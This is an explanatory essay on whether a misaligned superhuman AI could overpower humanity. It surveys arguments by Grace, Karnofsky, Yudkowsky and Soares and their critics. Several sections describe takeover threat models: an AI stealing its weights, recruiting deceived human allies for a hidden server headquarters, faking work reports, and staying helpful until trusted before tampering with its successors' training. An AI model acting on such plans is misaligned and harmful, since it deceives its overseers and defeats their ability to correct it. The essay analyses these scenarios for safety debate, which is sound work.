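# Could a misaligned superhuman AI overpower humanity?

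## What the question asks

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. People who study the dangers of AI have argued for years about what would happen if such a system were also better than any human at most kinds of thinking. Some expect that it would take control of the world. Others think that it would fail, or that people would have plenty of time to stop it. The disagreement matters because most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the system winning at some point.

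### The argument in three claims

Katja Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she reconstructs the usual argument in three steps to look for flaws in it.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is worth money, and training may produce it even when nobody is trying to. A system with some goals may also have reason to remove the inconsistencies among them, which would make it more goal-directed still.
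2. Their goals will probably be bad, about as bad by human lights as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human values exactly, and most other goals give a system some reason to want control of everything. Even if people found an acceptable goal, they have no reliable procedure for giving it to a machine.
3. These systems will be able to overpower humanity. They might do it quickly, through extraordinary skill at strategy and weapons design or through a cycle of self-improvement. Or they might do it gradually, because greater intelligence lets them gather money and influence faster than people can.

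Grace herself concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, and that she does not see how anyone gets to thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

Grant the first two claims, and the third is what remains: given AI systems that want the wrong things and would take control if they could, would they succeed? This is a narrower matter than the overall chance of disaster, which is roughly a product:

P(takeover) = P(people build such systems) × P(their goals are bad, given that) × P(they win, given both)

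Published estimates are usually for the product of all three factors. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reports that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Someone who accepts 10% for the product and thinks the first two factors are each one half must put the last at 40%. With lower values for the first two, a person could think takeover unlikely overall and still think that a misaligned AI would probably win.

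### Overpowering, and what it is not

Overpowering humanity means gaining control over its future against its will, in a way people cannot reverse. The literature on catastrophic risk often groups this with other outcomes. Bales and colleagues, for instance, use "catastrophic" for both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. We need to separate these outcomes to judge who would win.

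An AI could do enormous harm without overpowering humanity. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more. In one of his scenarios, several mediocre AIs attack early despite poor odds, because each expects a stronger rival to appear if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala also points out that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they commanded a nuclear arsenal. Evidence that an AI could kill a great many people is therefore weak evidence that it could take control.

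An AI could both overpower humanity and cause its extinction, but either could happen without the other. An AI in secure control might leave people alive because they were useful to it, or because killing them was not worth the effort. An AI could also kill everyone with a plague and then stop working when the power grid failed, without ever having controlled humanity.

Slow loss of influence is harder to separate from being overpowered. Sotala describes companies, governments and individuals handing one function after another to AI systems, each time for a profit, until the systems make all the decisions. People agreed to every step, so nothing has happened against their will yet. They are overpowered when they try to take the decisions back and the AIs can stop them. Grace's gradual version of the third claim has to reach that point to count. It might be hard to tell from outside whether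 it has, since nobody may have tried to take the decisions back.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other areas, "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala).

Such a lead depends on how strong the rivals are at the time. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online wiki, a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe against future attacks.

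History has few clear examples of a small group overpowering a much larger one. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had taken the empires' leaders hostage, unintentionally brought diseases, and won over many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that an AI could find local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. That reply is fair, but it also means that "a few hundred men" badly understates the force the conquests took.

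The other candidate was the atomic bomb, with which the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year after the war. One sceptic answered that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace commented that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route much harder. The commenters also discussed a rough estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of world output (ten trillion dollars). Another commenter thought the requirement too strong, since control of the main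 armies might be enough.

An AI with a decisive advantage would also have to choose to use it. People tend to refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that Bostrom thinks many of the factors that hold people back would not apply to an artificial system. An AI might also act before it has a decisive advantage. If two AIs are both preparing, each loses ground by waiting for the other to move first, so Sotala expects an AI to act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

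### Superhuman and superintelligent

Grace uses "superhuman" for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human, or large organisation of humans, at most mental tasks. Several objections to the third claim work only against the weaker system. For example, the objection that one brilliant person achieves little without a society behind them is a problem for an AI slightly better than the best scientist, but much less so for an AI that out-thinks whole societies. People who think an AI could take over often answer that a superhuman AI would soon become, or build, a superintelligent one, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

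Sotala argues that an AI needs only the capabilities that matter for taking over, not superhuman ability at everything. He names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. How good the AI would have to be at each depends on the defences it faces.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). She compares them to three ways a baker can be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

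A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. According to Grace's summary, the components of digital hardware are ten million times as fast as neurons. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and when a plan depends on an experiment or a delivery, thinking faster would not shorten the wait.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Such a system is good at work that divides into parts, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Some work does not divide well. Grace suggests that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. She also notes that companies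 and governments, the nearest things people have to collective intelligences, are slower than their members.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual analogy for its advantage over people is the gap between people and other animals. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to reason about, because nobody has explained well what it would mean for the quality of thought to be ten times higher.

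Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. But a struggle for control may be decided before then. A million fast copies of a good engineer would start with different strengths from one mind of a wholly new kind, and people would need different defences against them.

### Four contests

People who disagree about whether AI would win often have different contests in mind. The simplest is one AI against one person, as when a program beats the world champion at chess. Most tests of AI measure something close to this, but it has the least bearing on whether AI could take over.

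Setting one AI against all of humanity is a much more demanding test, because the work of many people adds up, though not on every task. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to difficulty nine. Then humanity as a whole cannot solve a ten, and Grace remarks in a footnote that the first AI that can is only mildly better than the best human, yet ahead of the entire species. Much of the dispute is about how much of a takeover consists of problems like that, and how much is ordinary work that a hundred thousand people do better than one.

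Grace's third claim is strictly about many AIs against humanity, since she writes of a set of systems "of a scale likely to occur". Bales and colleagues call the relevant advantage supernumerosity. Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if the copies cooperated they might seize power by numbers alone. The total amount of thinking matters more here than the ability of any one system. Grace thinks that AIs that together slightly exceed the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while AIs that together match a million present-day civilisations probably could. Only some of the total would go to takeover, because part of it would belong to systems with no goals of their own and most of the rest might go to the jobs people had assigned.

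The remaining contest is between autonomous AI and people who have AI of their own. An autonomous AI, or agent, chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal with little human direction. A tool AI does a bounded task for a person, who sets the goal and judges the result. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in 2012, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only shows him the route, and he does the driving. A self-driving taxi, by contrast, takes an address, then plans the route and drives it. If people keep getting tools as good as the agents, an AI that would easily defeat the unaided humans of an earlier decade may be only a little ahead of the humans it actually faces.

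The line between an AI that serves as a tool and one that is in control is not sharp. Sotala imagines a company whose AI only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. The AI effectively runs the company even though it is formally a tool.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now write software, operate computers and answer hard academic questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new ones between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they come from set tasks with no opponent. Anthropic also offers a version with fewer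 safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and restricts who may use it. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from those three companies and Meta in the year to 18 November. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that weekly requests per active business user to the company's frontier models grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November.

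Five positions on the third claim recur in the debate. One is that AI would win, because it would think better than people or because there would be so many copies of it. Another is that human power comes mostly from society, with its shared knowledge and institutions, so a newcomer would gain little from intelligence alone. Some hold that the world is too unpredictable for long plans to work, however intelligent the planner. Others expect people with AI tools to keep pace with autonomous systems, at least on the large, slow tasks that decide who holds power. And some think that AIs would mostly restrain one another, through rivalry and through laws and bargains they would have their own reasons to keep.

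## The case that AI would win, by better thinking or by numbers

People who expect a misaligned AI to win give two main reasons. Some think it would reason so much better than people that it would win in a way nobody could foresee. Others think there would be so many AIs that they could outwork and outspend humanity, even if none of them was cleverer than a talented person. The two arguments are independent, so if extra intelligence turns out to add little power, a very large number of AIs of human-level intelligence might still be enough.

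### Better thinking

Bostrom's version rests on what he calls "cognitive superpowers", meaning mental abilities vastly beyond the human level. Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. An AI that had them could:

- do its own research on building better AI, and end up with a system that has extraordinary other abilities
- break into software all over the world
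- manipulate human psychology
- quickly make vast wealth for itself or for people allied with it
- make better plans than people can imagine, and avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop
- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat human armies.

These abilities would serve different purposes in a takeover. The weapons would win an open fight. Before the AI had any weapons, hacking, manipulation and money would get it the servers, factories and human helpers it needed, and good planning would keep people from noticing in time. If self-improvement works quickly enough, skill at AI research could give the AI any abilities it lacked. An AI with all of these abilities would very probably win, so the argument depends on the reasons to expect an AI to get that far ahead.

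Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, co-founder and president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to explain why a misaligned superhuman AI would win in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter on the fight is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the doubts it addresses, such as how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer. They have in mind a superintelligence that is "smarter than humanity collectively". Two accounts of the book, Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), together give four premises for the argument.

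1. There is a lot left to discover. A superintelligence could draw on science and technology that people do not yet understand, and so use strategies that no human can anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.
2. Machines have physical advantages over brains. Besides thinking perhaps thousands of times faster than a person, a machine could remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality.
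3. An AI can reach the physical world from a computer. It could pay people or blackmail them, hack the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control robots. The book's example is a language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, which asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through its audience's donations.
4. Experiments would not hold it up for long. In biochemistry, for instance, it would run simulations, get everything it could out of existing data, and design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

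Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the AI would win. They separate "hard calls" about the details of how things play out from "easy calls" about where things end up. Their favourite example is the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will beat a human player even though nobody can say which moves it will make. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes the same attitude more generally to people who fear superintelligence, who think it impossible to predict precisely what one would do after escaping human control.

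So a hole in one particular plan doesn't refute the book. The book tells a story in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. Sable gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves. But Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the book presents this story as just an example. If the pandemic would fail, some other move might work.

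This argument offers no plan to check, so confidence in it has to come from the premises and the analogies. Both analogies are weaker than they look. People are sure Stockfish would win because it has played a great many games, under fixed rules and from an even start. No AI has a comparable record of taking over a world, and humanity would start with nearly all the resources. The cavalry regiment would certainly lose, but the army that beats it relies on two centuries of mines, factories and training. A general in 1825 who somehow worked out how to build a tank could not have had one ready for his next battle. The comparison supports the claim that the side with far better technology wins, but it doesn't settle how an AI would get that technology while people still had time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares need their fourth premise for that.

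They also make a bolder claim. AI Frontiers says that in the book's story, even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, because it could make many copies of itself that all worked towards the same goal, thought faster than people and never needed a break. This argument relies on speed and numbers rather than on moves that nobody could foresee, and it needs the support that Karnofsky tries to give it.

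### What reviewers accepted and what they disputed

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticises the book for leaving assumptions undefended, but calls the case that AI would win its strongest part. The review accepts that people would be doomed if they built an AI that was smarter than any human who ever lived, could do anything a human has ever done, could carry out long-term plans, and had no particular wish for people to live happily. There is little disagreement that some possible mind could defeat humanity, but reviewers mostly doubted that an AI would reach that point without anyone stopping it.

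*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides this part of the book's case into two claims, that the AI evades containment and that it gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Kraus objects to both.

On containment, Kraus begins with the distinction between intelligence and power. At every obstacle Sable gets past, people could make takeover harder. Developers could take warning signs seriously, such as an AI starting to think in a language its interpreters can barely understand. Better security at AI companies might stop Sable from stealing its weights, and better security at biology laboratories might stop it from starting a pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could continuously read a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice.

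Kraus also finds the people in the story oddly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI even after years of plague.

These are good objections to the story, but weaker ones against the general claim. A superintelligence would avoid hardened laboratories and monitored inboxes and look for a route people had forgotten to defend. The same measures would help much more against the "moderately genius" AI, which might not find another route.

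Kraus allows that an AI could speed up research a great deal, but he thinks inventing something like the self-replicating factories might be hard, especially for an only moderately superhuman AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had the same reaction. In his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that when the story's nanotechnology starts to consume the Earth's surface in hours or days, a large part of him protests that there must be "practical bottlenecks" the story has left out. A commenter on the post complained that every story of this kind depends on an AI indistinguishable from magic.

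Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the AI could build in large margins for error and so need few experiments. Whether that is right depends on how much a very good mind could learn from data that people already have. It could learn everything about chess from the rules alone. It could surely learn less about how new molecules behave inside living bodies, but nobody knows how much less, and neither side has a way to measure it. The reviewers are therefore right that the fourth premise is unproven, though Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that nobody has refuted it.

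Kraus also points out that by the time a full superintelligence exists, there could be billions of competent AI agents, as well as billions of people, who do not want any single agent to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so they might collude against the people who run them. Kraus replies that people might not need perfect control over their AIs to prevent widespread collusion.

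### Winning by numbers

In an interview with Rob Wiblin (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*), Karnofsky says one can make the whole case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. The AIs would be as capable as the most capable people, and there would be a huge number of them. Wiblin adds that this argument avoids the common doubts about whether being smarter helps much in an unpredictable world. At some point, 99% of the thoughts on Earth might be happening on computer chips.

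In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that people consistently build AIs with human-like skill at research and planning, and that these AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether they would succeed, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He suggests picturing a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as Earth's, who live on another planet and are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and that they should also be alarmed by a similar number of AIs without bodies.

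He gets the size of the population from a simple fact about AI. Training a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever has just trained it owns enough hardware to run a great many copies:

copies running for one year = computing used in training ÷ (computing one copy uses per second × seconds in a year)

He draws on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report for his inputs. The report estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. The AI in his example can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.

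1. Training takes 10^30 operations.
2. One copy uses 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is enough for about 317 million copies to run for a year.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years of running time, or "several hundred million copies for about a year each". By his comparisons, that is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population of roughly five billion. If anything, the comparison with workers understates the copies' labor, because a copy running all year works about 8,800 hours and a full-time worker about 2,000. The copies would work as many hours as nearly 1.4 billion full-time workers.

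The estimated number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that number, to 10^15 operations per second, would give 32 million copies. His figure for the computing used in training is also about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the year he assumes. He notes, though, that a later arrival would make the population larger, and that the report's central assumptions taken together would also give a higher figure than his. An error of ten times in either direction wouldn't much affect his point, because he treats the first population as a starting point. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies with the hardware they had. Starting from his estimate, they would need about sixteen times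 as much capacity to match the number of working-age people.

The calculation estimates the maximum number of copies of a future AI system that a given amount of hardware could run, assuming the system can do a remote worker's whole job. The number actually running would also depend on how much work their owner had for them. Counting the agents that a company runs today therefore can't confirm or refute the estimate.

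### People own the hardware

An obvious objection is that these millions of AIs would run on machines that people own. People could switch them off, and until they did, the owners would collect whatever the AIs earned. Grace thinks AIs will probably not receive wages, since they don't need pay to do the work their developers trained them for. If a company rents out a million AI engineers, the company keeps the money. An AI could still gain a little influence through its work. Grace imagines one that writes advertisements to the customer's requirements but slips in material that slightly furthers its own goals. But an AI would gain power much more slowly this way than by owning a fortune.

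Karnofsky agrees in the Cold Takes essay that the off switch would make things harder for the AIs. If everyone knew what they were planning, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories, and he suggests several ways to get one.

The AIs could recruit people through deception, threats or an honest promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. Those people would rent servers and buy land for them. The AIs' headquarters would then officially be human property, which would make it hard for the authorities to spot. The AIs could also exploit security holes in a company's systems to use its server farm for their own purposes while it appeared to be doing the company's work. If armies had already put AIs in charge of drones and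 other weapons, the AIs might simply defend territory or make a deal with a government.

The AIs at the headquarters would then make money and expand. They might gain enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. When the AIs there were ready to attack, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could shut down any AIs they caught, but they would then lose the use of their own servers and robots during the fight.

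Karnofsky thinks that restricting AI to a small part of the world's computing would not remove the danger. He borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that broke into a few servers could copy itself, find human allies and begin to earn money. From outside, this might look like people renting computers to trade on the financial markets.

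*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a fallacy that people could pull the plug if things went wrong, and quotes Lukas Gloor's remark that an AI could send out copies of its source code. This would help an AI survive more than it would help it build up numbers, because each copy needs a machine to run on. Hundreds of millions of copies would need about as much hardware as the largest training run in Karnofsky's example. An escaped AI could probably hide a few copies, but to hide a population the size of a country, it would have to deceive or win over a great many hardware owners until it had built up its strength. The argument therefore depends more on Karnofsky's points about human allies and faked work reports than on his arithmetic.

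### How much of the thinking would go towards takeover

The point that Grace makes about the total amount of AI thinking, only part of which would go towards takeover, is also an objection to Karnofsky, because nobody has established the quantities. It amounts to another product:

thinking aimed at takeover = total AI thinking × share done by systems with goals × share those systems spend on their own goals × share of that spent on seizing power

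Karnofsky assumes that all the AIs are working together to overthrow humanity, which sets the last three terms close to one. To use some invented fractions instead, suppose half of his 317 million copies have goals, those copies spend a tenth of their effort on their own purposes, and a tenth of that effort goes into seizing power. The effort spent on seizing power would then equal the work of about 1.6 million copies, or roughly one for every three thousand people of working age. That would still be a formidable organisation, but no longer one comparable to humanity as a whole.

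Grace illustrates how this could matter with a scenario in which AI thinking is at first a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, and the part that goes into scheming is too small to seize much power quickly. AI does most of the world's thinking only after several decades, and by then people have had long practice at dealing with its attempts to grab power.

Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars is a good reply to part of this. People who might join a revolution mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks, then move from peace to fighting very quickly when they see a real chance to win together. AIs could likewise put almost none of their effort into takeover for years, while they did their jobs well and people gave them more to do, and then put in nearly all of it within days. A low share today would therefore be little comfort. But the reply works only if the AIs can all recognise the right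 moment and trust each other to act on it, so the argument then depends on cooperation rather than quantity.

By April 2026, Grace expected an "incoming ocean of new cognitive labor" (Grace 2026, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*). She describes AI as the industrialisation of thinking, which until recently came only from human brains and so was slow to scale up and expensive to use. She thinks it likely that most of this new thinking will be controlled by AI agents whose values are bad for people's long-term future. A post on the AI Impacts blog adds that gradually outcompeting people as workers, investors and persuaders would be enough for AIs to take over.

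In the slides for her talk *Will AI end everything?*, she turns the objection into something one could try to estimate, by comparing the thinking that works towards bad futures with the thinking that works towards good ones. Karnofsky's argument looks different under this comparison, because people can copy AIs too. In the 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he describes a possible good ending in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and hold them in check, much as law-abiding people now do with criminals. If numbers decide the outcome, whether 317 million copies are a threat or a defence depends on which side they take.

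### Whether a later system would cross the threshold

In *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue that developers will build AI systems more capable than the one Grace considers. She gives reasons why an AI somewhat more capable than the best human might not win. But people want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and Jenner and Treutlein expect them to build systems that can achieve them. Competition also makes easy goals harder. An AI that places political advertisements well enough to win an election is no longer good enough once the other party has one too. At some point, they say, people will set tasks harder than overpowering humanity, and a system that can do those tasks will also be able to overpower humanity.

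If they are right, Grace's objections bear only on timing. The first superhuman AI may well fail, and for years only a small share of AI thinking may go into takeover, but the outcome depends only on whether some later system crosses the threshold.

The argument's comparison of difficulty leaves a gap. Curing every disease might be harder than overpowering humanity, but an AI that could do the first might still be poor at the second, because people can read its emails, cut off its electricity or change their passwords to stop it. Jenner and Treutlein do say that AI will be better at taking over the world than people are at defending it, but they present this as something most of their readers will already accept, so it does little to persuade anyone who doesn't.

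Their argument also depends on people continuing to build AI. They agree that nobody would knowingly deploy a system that would lead to disaster, but they think developers might not notice that things were going badly, or might rely on safety methods that suddenly failed above a certain level of capability. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sudden failure, because methods tested on AIs too weak to kill everyone may not work on the first one that can. Kraus sees no strong reason to expect one. Without a sudden failure, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

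Critics also reply to Jenner and Treutlein that the threshold for takeover will rise. An AI that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail against the world that exists when someone builds it, because people will have had more practice at controlling AI and will have other AIs to help them. Advances in weapons have likewise strengthened both attackers and defenders. A single soldier has become far more dangerous over the centuries, and a modern force much smaller than the 168 men who began the conquest of the Inca Empire could probably defeat that empire. But no soldier can hold even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons improved as well. Someone who looked only at the soldier might have wrongly predicted that one would eventually be able to conquer the world.

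In the discussion that followed, one of the two agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well. They then argued that AI will probably improve much faster than people get better at handling it. How much other AIs can help depends on supervision methods that nobody yet knows to be good enough.

The rejoinder does show that continued improvement in AI is not enough for a takeover. The attacker must be ahead of the defences at some point, which may never happen if both improve at the same rate. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, since by definition people could not reverse a takeover. If the chance of a successful takeover stayed at 1% a year, the total over a century would be about 63%. If improving defences halved the chance every year, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. So the argument that some system must eventually win holds only if defences fail to improve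 fast enough, and the first few years matter much more than the word "eventually" implies.

### Karnofsky on whether takeover is easy or hard

In July 2025, Karnofsky returned to the question in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He was working at Anthropic by then and is married to its president, so he has a personal stake in how people see the company. Wiblin asked him whether an AI takeover would be fairly straightforward, or unlikely because the AIs would be outnumbered and at a disadvantage.

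His answer depended on how advanced the AIs were. If almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he thought people would be in serious trouble, especially if the AIs were very superhuman. He guessed that the AIs' main obstacle would be coordinating with each other, for instance across different companies. But he thought people might be able to make takeover "really hard or basically impossible" while AIs were still at roughly human level, and use that time to get valuable work out of them. This is more hopeful than the essay, in which a large enough population of human-level AIs would probably find a way to win, but the essay had assumed that the AIs would coordinate, which he now considered their likely obstacle.

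He also said that the AI's ideal strategy would be to do nothing at first. If it was always helpful and honest, nobody would have a reason to worry, and people would put it in charge of more and more until it was writing everyone's code. By the time it acted, it would already have won. He thought this would leave safety researchers in an almost impossible position, because they would have no bad behaviour to point to.

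Wiblin objected that a patient AI's developer might replace it with a newer model that did not share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. He thought its best option might then be to tamper quietly with its successors' training, so that they turned out more like it or at least willing to make deals. It might also befriend people and complain, perhaps truthfully, that humans treated AIs unfairly, until it had a political movement behind it.

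He thought a biological weapon was one of the worst choices an AI could make at this stage. It would anger and alert everyone without putting the AI in control, and people would respond by trusting AIs less, using them less, or switching them off. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, takes nearly the opposite approach, and the pandemic comes before it is a true superintelligence.

If Karnofsky is right about the early stage, the main places to defend are in AI development rather than where a war would be fought. He would watch most closely for AIs interfering with the training of other AIs and with research on making them safe, since developers may well ask the same systems to help with both. He would also treat AIs as well as possible, so that they had fewer real grievances to recruit people with, and advance safety research quickly enough that waiting would be risky for the AIs.

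## The case that power comes from society, not from individual intelligence

Grace thinks people are powerful mostly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She therefore disagrees with an argument often made by people who expect an AI to win, that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent still would dominate humans. In her view, being cleverer than any one person gives an AI much less power than it seems.

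### The Stone Age genius

Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, a present-day American of ordinary ability. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, but Bob can have drinks delivered from other continents, along with furniture and electronics. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced much of what Bob enjoys. Bob also has far more people to cooperate with and better ways of doing it. He has banks and the internet, while Alice's people might hold an occasional meeting of several tribes.

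The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the same point about science in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They credit the scientific revolution with growing the economy roughly 10,000-fold, even though people still had the same brains as hunter-gatherers. They say Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was smarter.

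Grace concludes that an AI only as smart as a human, with no society behind it, would do about as well as Alice, but expects one with every advantage of modern society to do much better. Even if that AI were twice as smart as any human, it would not have technology twice as good. One person adds almost nothing to the technology that everyone shares, and doubling that contribution would still add almost nothing. The AI could just buy a larger share of what is already for sale.

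Her main example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to build a better weapon than a hundred thousand people can. Such an AI might greatly reduce the effort one research project needs, but it would not outdo humanity across many projects at once. The exceptions are problems that depend on the few best people in a field, or that hardly anyone is working on.

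Grace allows that a few individuals may have kept the project from taking twice as many person-years, and guesses that they were mostly the people running it. This is a large concession, because people who halve the work of a hundred thousand others have contributed as much as all of them together. But a brilliant organiser can only do that with a hundred thousand people to organise, and an AI would need a way to get them.

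What people can get from their society also depends on their position in it. A president can do more than an ordinary citizen, who can do more than someone with no right to work. Grace points out that people may choose to give AIs a weak position. She imagines AIs that own nothing, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere. These imagined AIs are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that people will come to see them as an oppressed minority and willingly hand them power.

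### How much power intelligence buys

If intelligence were the main source of power, we would expect the cleverest people to be running things, but Grace doesn't think they are. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

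Barak and Edelman cite better data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which gives the average army entrance test scores of Swedish men in several occupations.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
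| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The average doctor scores higher on intelligence tests than the average chief executive of a large company, who earns three times as much. If scores follow a bell curve, about one Swedish man in five scores above that average chief executive, so many men who were clever enough for the job did something else.

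The same table also contains evidence that intelligence matters, because chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company. Even a modest difference in average scores can mean a large difference in chances. If the heads of large companies vary in their scores as much as other men do, a man two standard deviations above the mean is about five and a half times as likely to be one of them as a man of average score. Intelligence seems to help a good deal but to be nowhere near enough on its own, though some of the gap might come from wealthier or better-connected families.

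A common objection is that these comparisons are all between humans, who differ little in ability compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Grace answers with evidence from chess. On the usual rating scale, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart, while rough guesses put an amateur only 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so they took around four decades to cross the human range. This is a good reply to the claim that human differences are tiny, but the objection is about minds above the human range. IQ scores only rank people against other people, so the income figures can't be extended to a superintelligence.

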